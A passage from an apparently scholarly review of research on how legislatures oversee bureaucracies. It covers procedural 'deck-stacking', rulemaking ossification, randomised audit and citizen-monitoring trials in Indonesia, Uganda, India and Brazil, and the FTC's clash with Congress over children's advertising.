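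Nixon's administration asked Congress to cancel the policy, without success. A compromise bill died on the last day of the 1976 session, and the act passed in 1977 differed little in substance from the agency's 1974 rule. The reversal problem would explain this, because the court had moved policy closer to what the House wanted, and the House could then block a return to the earlier policy.

We would see the same outcome if Congress had wanted to protect clean air from the start. McCubbins and colleagues think this unlikely, because the 1970 debates contain little about it and because Congress would hardly have argued for five years over something it had already decided. But one vote they report counts against their view. In 1976 Senator William Scott of Virginia proposed that, while a commission studied the subject, the act should not require or allow any federal standard stricter than the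 national limits. The Senate rejected this 74 to 17. Some senators may have been protecting a deal with the House, but if the Senate had disliked the policy and accepted it only because of the House, Scott would surely have won more than 17 votes.

Much of the argument in 1976 and 1977 was about procedure.

| Proposal | Who would probably have gained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| House: require "substantial evidence" for the agency's rules | Established industries, which hold much of the data | Dropped |
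| House: let companies cross-examine witnesses | Established industries | Written rebuttals only |
| House: let one chamber cancel a rule | Whichever chamber disliked the rule | Dropped |
| House: let the agency use its own lawyers in court | The House, against the president's Justice Department | The department kept overall control, but the agency's lawyers got a formal role |
| House: give the Federal Trade Commission a veto over long warranties on cars' pollution controls | Independent garages, which feared losing repairs to car dealers | No veto, but a shorter warranty |
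| Senator Moss of Utah: delay legislation on clean areas until a study was finished | States that wanted new industry | The Senate rejected it, 63 to 31 |

A hybrid procedure survived, more formal than ordinary notice and comment but without a trial-like hearing. For each rule, the agency had to open a public file containing its data, the comments, and the drafts it had sent to the White House budget office. If it departed from the advice of certain scientific bodies, it had to explain why. The Senate insisted that the new steps not apply to the agency's review of state plans, which contained most of the rules for existing factories.

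McCubbins and colleagues argue that elaborate procedures favour established companies over future ones, and they cite industry groups' support for the House's proposals as evidence. But only one of the three witnesses they cite spoke for a steel company. The others represented home builders and shopping centres, and home builders depend on new construction. A simpler explanation is that businesses of all kinds wanted to make it harder for the agency to regulate them.

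According to McCubbins and colleagues, most of these attempts to use procedure failed because other legislators recognized their purpose. This is good evidence that members of Congress try to use procedures against their opponents, but it is little evidence of whether doing so works. The history ends when the hybrid procedure took effect. Judging its results would require knowing whether old factories did better under the rules made after 1977 than they would have under the 1970 procedure, which is difficult because the same act also changed the substance of the law.

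### When legislators tie an agency's hands

Epstein and O'Halloran's study of major federal laws provides broader evidence about legislators' motives. For each law, they calculated the share of main provisions that gave the executive some discretion. They then checked which of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as deadlines, reporting duties, spending limits, public hearings and rights of appeal. If 20 of a law's 40 main provisions delegate power and the law contains seven of the 14 constraints, its delegation score is 50%. The constraints halve that, so the law scores 25% for discretion.

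The finding that Congress gives agencies less discretion under a president of the other party is what we would expect of legislators who distrust the executive, but the timing of divided government leaves room for doubt. Government was divided in 8 of the 22 years from 1947 to 1968 and in 20 of the 24 years from 1969 to 1992. If all laws became more detailed after the 1960s for some other reason, some of the same pattern would appear.

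In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan compared laws that American states had written at about the same time on managed care in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They counted the words in each state's laws, since a longer law on the same subject usually leaves the agency less to decide. Legislatures facing a governor of the other party wrote longer laws, but mainly where legislators had the resources to do so. A part-time legislature with few staff may distrust an agency just as much but be unable to write 40 pages of instructions. They also looked at labour laws in parliamentary democracies, where coalition and minority governments tended to write longer statutes than single-party majorities.

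Word counts are a crude measure, since a long law can still be vague. But the two studies used different measures and different legislatures and reached similar conclusions, so the claim that legislators choose their controls strategically is fairly well supported. That claim supports the theory of deck-stacking less than it seems to. When Huber and Shipan read statutes closely, they found that most of the detail specified the policy agencies were to carry out, and relatively little of it set procedures. Legislators seem to specify a good deal of policy in advance when they have the time and the staff, whereas the theory assumes that they often cannot.

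### Who turns up, and with what

Procedures can change who takes part. The best evidence is Bocar Ba's study, which found that having to travel farther discouraged people from complaining about the Chicago police. Few studies of legislatures and their agencies have evidence as convincing, because Congress seldom changes one procedure while leaving everything else alone.

The burden of proof affects how much evidence people bring to an agency. Drug companies bear this burden, so they pay for trials. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, chemical companies did not bear it and only had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office reported the agency's estimate that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. Drugs and chemicals differ in many ways, but chemical companies would very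 likely have supplied more data if they had carried the burden of proof.

People can take part in an agency's process without influencing its decision. An agency can read 10,000 letters and change nothing, or change a rule after one telephone call from a senator. We therefore need studies that follow the process through to the decision.

### The doctors who were about to lose money

Steven Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) is one of the few studies to do this. It examines a change in how Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, paid doctors. Medicare had paid them largely according to what they customarily charged, but in 1989 Congress ordered a new fee schedule based on the resources each service required. Supporters expected it to pay more for family doctors' work and less for many operations. The Health Care Financing Administration,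 which ran Medicare, published its proposed fees in July 1991, took comments, and published the final ones that November.

Balla measured influence by how responsive the agency was to each group of doctors during notice and comment. The agency was more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to help. If the procedure had favoured the groups the coalition wanted to help, the agency should have been most responsive to the intended beneficiaries.

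Responsiveness is a fair measure of what the comments achieved, but not of who gained overall, because a group that the proposal already favours has less to ask for. Suppose the proposal raises the fee for an office visit from $30 to $40 and cuts the fee for an operation from $1,000 to $700. After hearing from surgeons, the agency settles on $750 for the operation and leaves the visit at $40. The agency has responded only to the surgeons, but family doctors still gain the $10 per visit that Congress intended, and surgeons still lose $250 per operation.

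Balla warns that his results do not necessarily mean Congress had little influence over the agency. They suggest that certain procedures do not work as instruments of political control. Congress had other ways to influence the agency, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the new fees two weeks after the agency proposed them. Legislators may have wanted the agency to limit surgeons' losses after hearing from surgeons among their constituents. In that case, the agency was following the Congress of 1991 rather than the coalition of 1989.

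The case concerns one agency and one reform, so it cannot show how often procedures fail, but it is evidence against the idea that ordinary notice and comment acts as an autopilot. As Asimow had argued, everyone has the same right to comment, and people who are about to lose money have the strongest reason to use it.

Many American states also use more targeted procedures, which require agencies to analyse a proposed rule before adopting it by comparing its costs and benefits, assessing risks, or estimating its economic impact. Neal Woods surveyed state administrators about who influenced the content of their rules. Where agencies had to do such analyses, administrators reported less influence by elected officials, especially if the rule had to pass a cost-benefit test. This is surprising because legislators might expect the analyses to make agencies more answerable to them.

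Requiring analysis may weaken politicians' influence by giving officials a respectable answer to a politician who wants something else. Legislatures may also demand analysis from agencies over which they already have little influence. And administrators may misjudge, or prefer not to admit, how much politicians sway them. The result still goes against the theory, which predicts more influence where these procedures apply.

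Asbestos regulation provides the clearest sign that a procedure can change a decision. In 1991 a court rejected most of the Environmental Protection Agency's asbestos ban, relying on both the evidence standard and a clause that required the agency to choose the least burdensome rule that would work. For the next 25 years the agency did not ban any other existing chemical under that part of the law. Congress removed the clause in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned the one type of asbestos that companies still imported. Few American companies used asbestos by then, so the agency faced much less opposition, but the long gap is hard to explain without the legal test.

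There is good reason to think that a strict legal test can stop an agency from acting, but much less reason to think that procedures reliably benefit the parties their designers meant to help.

### Do procedures slow agencies down?

Since the early 1990s, many American legal scholars have believed that federal rulemaking is "ossified". In their view, courts, presidents and Congress have imposed so many requirements on agencies since the 1970s that agencies can no longer make necessary rules in a reasonable time. Some wanted drastic remedies, including an end to judicial review of rules.

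The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and the law professor Jason Webb Yackee have tested this belief repeatedly. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that agencies issued a sizeable number of rules relatively quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect weakened and might reverse as a proposal got older.

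An agency that faces many procedural hurdles might do more of its work before it publishes a proposal, which would make the official process look fast. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) notes that Yackee and Yackee also timed rules from the advance notices that agencies sometimes publish before a proposal, which partly addressed this problem. The bigger limitation was that their data began in the 1980s, after the slowdown had supposedly happened.

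Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or adopted from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years before 1976 with the years after. They looked at how many rules the department made, how many proposals became final, how long this took, and how often the department used informal policy statements instead. They found mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious or widespread slowdown. In the supposedly ossified years, agencies still made historically large numbers of rules relatively quickly.

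The law professor Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that nothing in the study undermined the ossification thesis. The dispute is partly about what counts as too slow. In a shorter piece of the same title, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he proposes relying on people who know the agencies' work, a great many of whom say that ossification causes serious problems. These people know things that a count of rules leaves out. But those who work on a rule will notice the months that a procedure adds more readily than the bad rule it prevented elsewhere.

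A count also treats every rule alike, so one of the Interior Department's annual duck-hunting rules counts as much as a ban on asbestos. Suppose that 95 of an agency's 100 rules are routine and take six months each, while five are fiercely contested and take two years. If new procedures stretch the contested rules to six years, the average rises only from 6.9 months to 9.3, and the typical rule still takes six months. Yet the five slow rules might matter more to the public than all the others. A count also leaves out rules that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose in court.

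The most recent test, Yackee and Yackee's (2025) *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states. It casts doubt on the idea that procedural constraints hold state agencies back. The leaders' answers suggest that these agencies issue many rules and do so quickly. An earlier study of state regulation by Stuart Shapiro also found little sign of ossification. A survey depends on what agency leaders remember and are willing to say, but leaders who felt constrained by procedure would have had good reason to complain.

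Together, these studies make it unlikely that procedures have halted ordinary rulemaking. They leave open whether procedures badly delay a small number of important rules, and the asbestos case suggests that they sometimes do. The findings are awkward for the theory of deck-stacking as well as for its critics. McCubbins and colleagues expected delay to give politicians time to intervene before an agency changed policy. If most rules go through quickly despite the required steps, politicians usually have less time to intervene.

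### Agencies can use procedure too

Agencies have choices within the procedures that legislators impose, although the theory treats procedures as something agencies obey. An agency decides how plainly to explain a proposal, how long to accept comments, and when to publish the final rule. In *Bending the Rules* (2019), the political scientist Rachel Potter argues that agencies use these choices to protect their rules from overseers.

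She collected data on thousands of proposed federal rules from the mid-1990s onwards and compared how agencies handled them in friendly and unfriendly political conditions. She measured how agencies wrote the proposals, how long they gave people to comment, and how long they took to issue a final rule. Agencies tend to hold a rule back when they face a hostile president, Congress or court, and to hurry it through when conditions improve.

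Overseers may cause some of this delay. A hostile White House can delay a rule during its own review, and a worried agency may spend longer on its evidence because it expects to need it. Either would slow rules when overseers are unfriendly, even if officials were not timing them deliberately. Potter's interviews with officials and lobbyists make deliberate timing more believable than the dates alone would, but they cannot show how much of the delay it explains.

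Her account raises a more basic problem for procedures meant to warn legislators early. Officials often settle on a policy, and talk to the groups that will support it, before they publish anything. McCubbins and colleagues expected the courts to prevent this, because building support for a rule in advance would prove that the agency had already made up its mind. In practice, an agency can consult widely while drafting, and courts rarely treat ordinary consultation as proof of a closed mind.

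By the time the agency invites public comment, it may have allies ready to defend its proposal and a good deal of work it doesn't want to throw away. The 1977 Clean Air Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the public file to include the drafts that the agency sent to the White House budget office. But the agency does not have to open the file until it publishes the proposal.

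## Randomised trials of audits and citizen monitoring

Committees choose which agencies to question, and legislators choose which procedures to impose, so researchers who study hearings and procedures can seldom be sure what caused a change. Suppose an auditor visits the offices that lose the most money to theft, and the visits cut their average loss from 30% of their budgets to 20%. If the other offices lose 15%, a researcher who compares the two groups afterwards will wrongly conclude that audits increase theft. Careful comparisons by Feinstein and by Ban and Hill reduced this problem but could not eliminate it.

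In a randomised trial, a lottery determines which offices the auditor visits. Any difference between the visited and unvisited offices before the audits is then due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

Researchers cannot randomly assign congressional oversight to federal agencies, so they have run trials on village projects, local governments and factories instead. The wrongdoing in these trials is mostly theft, bad workmanship or pollution above a legal limit, which few people would openly defend. An agency that exceeds its mandate usually has a legal argument and some supporters. The overseers also differ from Congress, because an audit office or a regulator can often act without the consent of two chambers and a president. The trials can therefore show whether monitoring changes behaviour when people broadly agree on what counts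 as a violation, but none of them measured mandate creep.

### An audit for every road

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reports a trial in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a grant from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village government's usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers.

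Normally a project had about a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random, the study's staff announced before construction began that the auditors would certainly come. They would check the accounts, inspect the road and read out their findings at an open village meeting. Olken randomised by subdistrict instead of by village because officials talk to their neighbours, and those in villages not selected for audits might have feared a visit too.

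The official accounts could not reveal theft, since each team had to account for every rupiah it received. So after construction, engineers dug holes in each road to measure the sand, rocks and gravel, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken defined missing spending as the difference between what a village claimed to have spent and the estimated cost of its road. To allow for the sand that always blows away or sinks into the ground, the team built four short test roads from known quantities of material and later measured how much they could still find. This allowance is rough, so the overall level of missing spending is less certain than the difference between the two groups.

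Villages that were not promised an audit could not account for 27.7% of their spending on the roads, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. If audits had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. When Olken compares only villages from the same district that had been in the programme equally long, the estimated reduction falls to 4.8 percentage points and is no longer clearly different from zero. This comparison in effect discards 13 of the 50 groups, because either all or none of the villages he could measure in them were promised an audit. When he includes culverts, retaining walls and other small works built with the roads, both methods give a reduction of about nine points. His summary figure of eight points is reasonable, but the true effect could easily be several points larger or smaller.

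The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so in most villages the auditors had not yet been able to correct anything. The auditors had also visited one village per subdistrict during construction, to show that the threat was real, but the effect there was no larger. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the expectation of an audit. This is good evidence that an ex post control can change an official's behaviour in advance.

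Weak evidence of theft and a low risk of prosecution help explain why nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly faults in the paperwork. In 38% of villages the team had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17% it lacked receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so a thief mainly risked public embarrassment, having to return the money, or losing the next election. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimates that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%. The lottery did not decide when villages held elections, so this is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is consistent with audits working better when the official has more to lose.

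The auditors did not check who had been given jobs on the project. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of the households surveyed had any such work. Officials may have rewarded their families with jobs because stealing had become riskier, or they may have wanted a better road and trusted their relatives to work hard. Olken leans towards the first explanation, partly because officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, but he calls the evidence suggestive. If he is right, corruption fell by less than the drop in missing spending implies, although the relatives may still have done useful work.

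Each audit cost about $335, plus $31 worth of villagers' time, and prevented an estimated $468 of theft. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for much less money, but he did not test this. He also warns that this was a single, short experiment, and that officials who met the same auditors every year might learn to bribe them.

### Inviting the villagers to complain

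Olken used the same roads to test monitoring by citizens. The programme paid out each grant in three instalments. Before receiving the next one, the team had to explain its spending at a meeting open to the whole village. Only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults attended, most of them from the local elite. Olken (2005) explains in *Monitoring Corruption*, the working paper behind the published article, that Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without a written invitation. The village head normally issued the invitations, and so could invite mainly supporters.

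In about a third of the villages, chosen by a separate lottery, the study's staff had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each meeting. In another third, they also attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation, which people could return in a sealed box. A staff member then read a summary of the comments aloud at the meeting.

The invitations raised attendance by villagers outside the elite from about 16 to 29 per meeting, and where there were also forms, people returned an average of 140 per meeting. But missing spending was 25.2% in villages with neither, 23.0% in those with invitations alone and 22.8% in those with both, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

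The meetings changed only slightly. Both methods raised the chance that somebody would mention a problem that might involve corruption by less than three percentage points. The comment forms also raised the chance of a serious response, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, by 1.5 points, but only 3% of meetings produced one. Olken calculates that even if every additional serious response had ended theft in that village, average missing spending would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

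The averages combine very different results for wages and materials. In villages with invitations, about 18% of the money for unskilled wages was missing, compared with 37% in villages with neither method. Missing spending on materials did not fall, and materials made up more than two-thirds of the cost of a road. A common way of stealing wages was to persuade people to work as volunteers and then charge the project for their labour. A worker who discovered this at a meeting could demand the money. If the team bought too little gravel, the road would wear out sooner for everyone, but no single villager would gain much by confronting the team.

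Olken doubts that the difference arose because villagers knew more about wages than about gravel, since their suspicions of corruption matched overpricing of materials better than they matched missing wages. The invitations also did less to protect wages where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend. He treats this second finding as speculative, because projects that hire outsiders may differ in other ways. Together, the two findings suggest that people complain about what they personally stand to recover, which is a problem for any overseer who relies on complaints to protect the public as a whole.

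It also mattered who handed out the forms. In villages chosen by lot, schoolchildren took them home; in the others, neighbourhood heads, who were affiliated with the village government, distributed them. Missing spending was 17.9% where forms went through schools and 27.8% where they went through neighbourhood heads. Yet the comments returned through neighbourhood heads were more favourable, apparently because the heads had given the forms to people who were likely to approve of the project. An overseer who relied on the comments would therefore have given higher ratings to the villages where more money was missing.

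The comment forms are only a partial test of fire-alarm oversight, because the complaints went to a village meeting that the accused officials could influence. Buntaine and Daniels (2020), in *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, suggest that citizens' monitoring often fails because the information does not reach anyone senior enough in the bureaucracy to punish wrongdoing. They based a field experiment in Uganda on this idea. Their explanation is also plausible for Java, where a villager could fill in a form, hear it summarised at the meeting, and see nothing happen.

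### Do audits discourage complaints?

Olken reported the average effect of each method. Because he randomised audits and invitations separately, later researchers could also test whether citizen monitoring works differently when people know that an auditor is coming. The working paper *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista 2020) divided the villages to test this. It combined villages that received only invitations with those that also received comment forms, to get larger groups.

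| Invitations, with or without comment forms | Missing spending, ordinary 4% chance of an audit | Missing spending, certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Sent through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |
| Sent through neighbourhood heads | 30.5% | 18.2% |

In villages that were not certain to be audited, invitations sent through schools seem to have worked nearly as well as an audit, but they seem to have had no effect where an audit was certain. Invitations sent through neighbourhood heads made no difference in villages without a certain audit, presumably because the heads chose whom to invite. The original analysis averaged all these villages together for its main result, which makes citizen monitoring look weaker than it may be when officials cannot control who takes part.

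Gonzalez and his co-authors believe that a credible audit crowds out citizens' efforts. In their model, villagers attend a meeting if the satisfaction of taking part, plus the value of an honestly built road times how much their presence raises the chance of getting one, exceeds the trouble of going. Suppose a villager values an honestly built road at 100, gets no satisfaction from meetings and puts the trouble of attending at 5. Without an audit, the villager's presence might raise the chance of such a road from 40% to 50%, which is worth 10, so the villager attends. With an audit, it might raise the chance only from 90% to 91%, which is worth 1, so the villager stays at home.

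If this happens often, an overseer who adds inspections to a system of complaints may get less than the combined benefit of the two. The overseer may also lose a safeguard without noticing, because once people trust the inspectors and stop complaining, nobody will be watching if the inspectors are later dismissed or bribed.

The evidence for crowding out is thin, though. The researchers had usable measurements for 477 roads, or about 80 for each of the six figures in the table. In their main calculation, the effect of school-distributed invitations differs by 10.7 percentage points between villages that were certain to be audited and those that were not. This gap is statistically significant only by the looser of the usual standards. In their other calculations, which include the smaller works or compare the villages differently, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one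 about a quarter to half of the time.

They also looked for signs of discouragement at the meetings. Invitations brought in about 13 more villagers from outside the elite in villages without a certain audit and 10 to 11 more in villages with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence is better for serious responses, which invitations made more common in villages without a certain audit and slightly less common in audited ones. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But invitations raised the chance that somebody would mention possible corruption by almost the same amount in both groups, 2.7 and 2.6 percentage points, which weakens the claim that villagers left corruption to the auditors.

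Serious responses may have been rarer in audited villages because there was less theft to respond to. A simpler explanation for the figures in the table is also possible, since audits and complaints may prevent the same thefts. If about 20% of spending was missing for reasons neither method could affect, including errors in the allowance for lost sand, whichever method came first would leave little theft for the other to prevent, even if nobody became discouraged. An overseer who believed this would have good reason to keep both methods in case one failed.

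Gonzalez and colleagues argue that invitations distributed through schools are much better value than audits, with a net benefit of $714 per village compared with $245. They assume that the invitations cost nothing to print and deliver, which matters little because paper is cheap. They also assume that invitations prevent as much theft as audits do, but this depends on a comparison between small groups of villages.

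The trial could not test some of the ways audits and complaints might help each other. The auditors did the same work in every audited village, whatever the villagers had said, so they could not use complaints to decide where to look. In most villages they arrived only after the last meeting, too late to confirm a disputed accusation while the villagers were still deciding what to do about it. Lupia and McCubbins expected outside verification to make complaints more believable. Testing that would require a trial that lets auditors and villagers exchange information.

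### Overseers who would rather not find out

*Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?* (Raffler 2022) reports a trial in 260 local governments in Uganda, a setting closer to a legislature than village meetings are. In each government, an elected council was supposed to supervise career officials who managed the money and carried out projects. The officials had an average of 17 years of education and the councillors about ten. Many councillors depended on the officials for the information they needed to check the officials' work, which is an acute form of the problem of hidden information.

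A random draw assigned 150 of these governments to a programme run with the finance ministry. Councillors attended a one-day workshop on their powers and on how to read a budget. They then regularly received figures on what the government had allocated to local projects and what officials said they had spent. The other 110 governments received nothing. Nagawa's summary of the study for the American Political Science Association describes three rounds of data collection: a survey before the programme, another after eight months, and physical inspections of projects after twenty months.

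On average, the programme made councillors slightly more active, raising an index of oversight by about 0.10 standard deviations. They asked for more financial documents, but their average number of visits to schools and health centres barely rose.

The effect depended heavily on which party held power. In 178 of the 260 places, the ruling party held the top post in both the local government and the district above it, and the programme had no clear effect on oversight there. Elsewhere, it raised the index by 0.27 standard deviations, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Budget Transparency and Political Oversight in Uganda*. That is roughly enough to move a councillor from the middle of the ranking to the 61st percentile. Councillors in these places also became more likely to act against contractors who did poor work. The inspectors later found better projects, and users were more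 satisfied, but again only in these places.

Raffler concludes that politicians in ruling-party areas were afraid of uncovering misused money, because an official who diverted funds might have the approval of someone important in the party. Councillors in these areas were somewhat more likely to expect that a colleague who spoke up would face obstacles at the next election or lose programmes for the local parish. Making information easier to get does not help overseers who already suspect misuse and do not want to confirm it.

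The lottery did not decide which party governed where, so other differences between the places may explain part of this pattern. For example, places outside full ruling-party control had higher rates of primary education and less ethnic diversity. According to the *Online Appendices for Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?*, this comparison was not in the original analysis plan but was added after the eight-month survey, before anyone had analysed the later data. The finding about project quality therefore comes from testing a prediction made in advance, which makes it more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards.

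The original plan had focused on creating a fire alarm directed at the overseers themselves. In some places, the programme also trained councillors' electoral challengers and respected local people to demand that councillors explain what they were doing with the figures. People described this as toothless in interviews. Councillors apparently worried much less about challengers with budget information than about the ruling party.

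Researchers have also tested monitoring by ordinary citizens in Uganda, with conflicting results. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson found in 2009 that health services improved when communities met staff and discussed how to hold them to account. A later and much larger trial by Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson found little evidence that pressure from citizens changes how health workers behave. The trials don't rule out a benefit in particular places, but there is a good deal of evidence that public meetings don't work reliably.

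### Who pays the auditor

The auditors in Java worked for the government and had no stake in the roads, but many auditors work for the organisation they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer.

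Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Their trial covered 473 factories. About half of them followed the new rules for two years. Under these rules, a lottery assigned each factory an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors whose figures were more accurate earned more.

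Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust particles, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors had invented them. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

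Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest at the factories with the new ones, so the difference did not arise because one group employed better people. But the trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. An agency that still let factories choose their auditors but rechecked some of the readings might get much or very little of the benefit.

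Inspectors general whom the president can dismiss have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, as do auditors whom a factory can drop. The Gujarat trial is encouraging because changing the auditors' incentives quickly improved their reports, and the factories responded by polluting less.

### Letting inspectors choose, or drawing lots

The same four researchers also worked with the Gujarat regulator on its own inspections, and reported the results in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). In a sample of 960 factories, they roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group. Inspectors issued more citations to this group, but its factories complied only slightly more often than the others.

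The kind of visit may explain much of the difference from the Java result, in which more audits clearly reduced theft. The extra inspections in Gujarat went to randomly chosen factories, and they found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose. The regulator mostly kept its severe penalties for extreme cases, so a factory moderately above the limit could receive another visit, and even another citation, without expecting serious consequences.

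When the regulator could choose which factories to inspect, it concentrated its visits on those it expected to pollute most. The researchers estimate that these factories might receive ten discretionary inspections a year, while half of all factories would receive less than one. They also estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would. This estimate comes from a statistical model of the regulator's choices, fitted to the trial's results, rather than a direct comparison of two groups. It still shows how much an overseer can lose by ignoring what inspectors know, even though the researchers found that this regulator had poor information about pollution.

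Letting inspectors choose whom to audit also lets them spare particular officials. Brazil's federal audit office dealt with this from 2003 by selecting municipalities in a public lottery, so mayors could not use their connections to avoid selection. It sent auditors to examine how the selected municipalities had spent federal money, and published the reports.

In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Because the lottery had assigned the earlier audits at random, the second group showed roughly how the first would have behaved without one. The previously audited municipalities had 8% fewer corrupt irregularities.

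A past audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. Using a model of politicians' incentives, the researchers conclude that most of the reduction came from greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. However, Ferraz and Finan had found earlier that Brazilian voters also punished mayors when audits exposed corruption, especially where a local radio station could spread the news.

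The Brazilian effect is smaller than the 30% relative reduction in Java, but the two studies measured different things. The Java study compared villages that knew an audit was coming with villages that had little reason to expect one. In Brazil, every municipality in the lottery risked an audit, so the study measured only the additional effect of having been audited before, and excluded any effect that risk had on corruption in all of them.

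The Brazilian study also relied on what auditors found, with no separate measurement by engineers. A mayor who has been audited once knows which documents auditors ask for. If some mayors used that knowledge to hide theft rather than stop stealing, corruption fell by less than 8%. But auditors who return to a place they know may find irregularities they missed the first time, which would make the true reduction larger than 8%.

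Brazil's audit office has since added other ways of choosing municipalities, including risk indicators, while keeping some lotteries. Using both makes sense because the Gujarat results favour targeting, while random draws still reach officials whom nobody would have dared to choose.

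## Case histories of enforcement bodies accused of exceeding their mandates

None of the trials measured mandate creep, so most of the evidence comes from the histories of particular agencies, and people often disagree about whether those agencies exceeded their mandates.

### The Federal Trade Commission and children's television

The Federal Trade Commission opened in March 1915. Kovacic and Winerman (2015) call it the first law enforcement agency designed "from the keel up" to deal with competition. Congress told it to prevent unfair methods of competition and in 1938 added unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers, but did not define "unfair". For most of its history the commission pursued one company at a time. Later it began to write rules for whole industries, and the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 confirmed its authority to do so.

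In 1978 the commission asked for comments on a staff proposal to ban television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something. For older children, the staff wanted to ban advertisements for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth. Consumer groups had petitioned for such rules.

The Federal Trade Commission had to publish its plans to restrict advertising to children, so the companies affected knew about them at once. Food manufacturers, toy makers, broadcasters and advertisers took their objections to Congress. They had plenty of allies because the commission was also suing oil and cereal companies and investigating insurers, used-car dealers and undertakers. Senators attacked the commission at hearings in September 1979. The following spring Congress let its funding lapse, and it briefly had to close. In May 1980 a new statute stopped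 the commission from banning advertising to children as unfair and let Congress veto its rules. The commission dropped the proposal in 1981.

Legislators therefore took about two years to correct the commission, and no rule on children's advertising ever took effect. This was fire-alarm oversight, because the affected companies complained and legislators then used a sanction that the commission could not ignore, though it is disputed what they corrected.

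The *National Journal* wrote in October 1979 that the Federal Trade Commission had gone far beyond its mandates. Weingast and Moran disagreed, pointing out that most of the rules under attack had begun in Congress or followed its prodding, and that members were still criticizing the commission for being slow as late as 1977. Michael Pertschuk, who became chairman in 1977, had run the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and written much of the legislation he then had to enforce.

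Weingast and Moran argued that it was the Senate's consumer subcommittee that had changed. It had 14 members in 1976 and six in 1977, only two of whom had served on it before. They measured senators' attitudes with the scores out of 100 that the liberal pressure group Americans for Democratic Action gives each senator. These scores alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on matters concerning the commission. Between 1977 and 1979 the average score for the whole Senate fell from 46 to 38, while the subcommittee's fell from 57 to 26.

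*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran 1983) tested whether the Federal Trade Commission acted independently or Congress controlled it, using estimates for 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee overseeing the commission scored higher for liberal voting, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose what credit costs. It brought a smaller share under older laws such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small shops from the discounts that suppliers give to chains. Weingast and Moran concluded that the commission had followed its overseers all along. In 1979 a new subcommittee reversed its predecessor's policies while the commission was still pursuing many of the old proceedings.

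If they are right, the episode was mainly coalition drift, and the commission got into trouble for doing what an earlier group of senators had asked. But their estimates stop three years before the clash. The estimates show the commission and the subcommittee moving together while relations were good, which could also have happened if both were responding to the consumer movement.

Terry Moe criticised this work in 1987. Wikisum's *Moe*, an anonymous set of student notes on his article, gives his main objections. One was that Weingast and Moran had left out the president. For years politicians had used the commission to give their supporters jobs and had expected it to do little. After a critical report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed the idle staff and turned the commission into an active defender of consumers. Congress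 went along, but many members resisted because they did not want to lose the jobs. A study that compares the commission only with a subcommittee will attribute Nixon's changes to the subcommittee.

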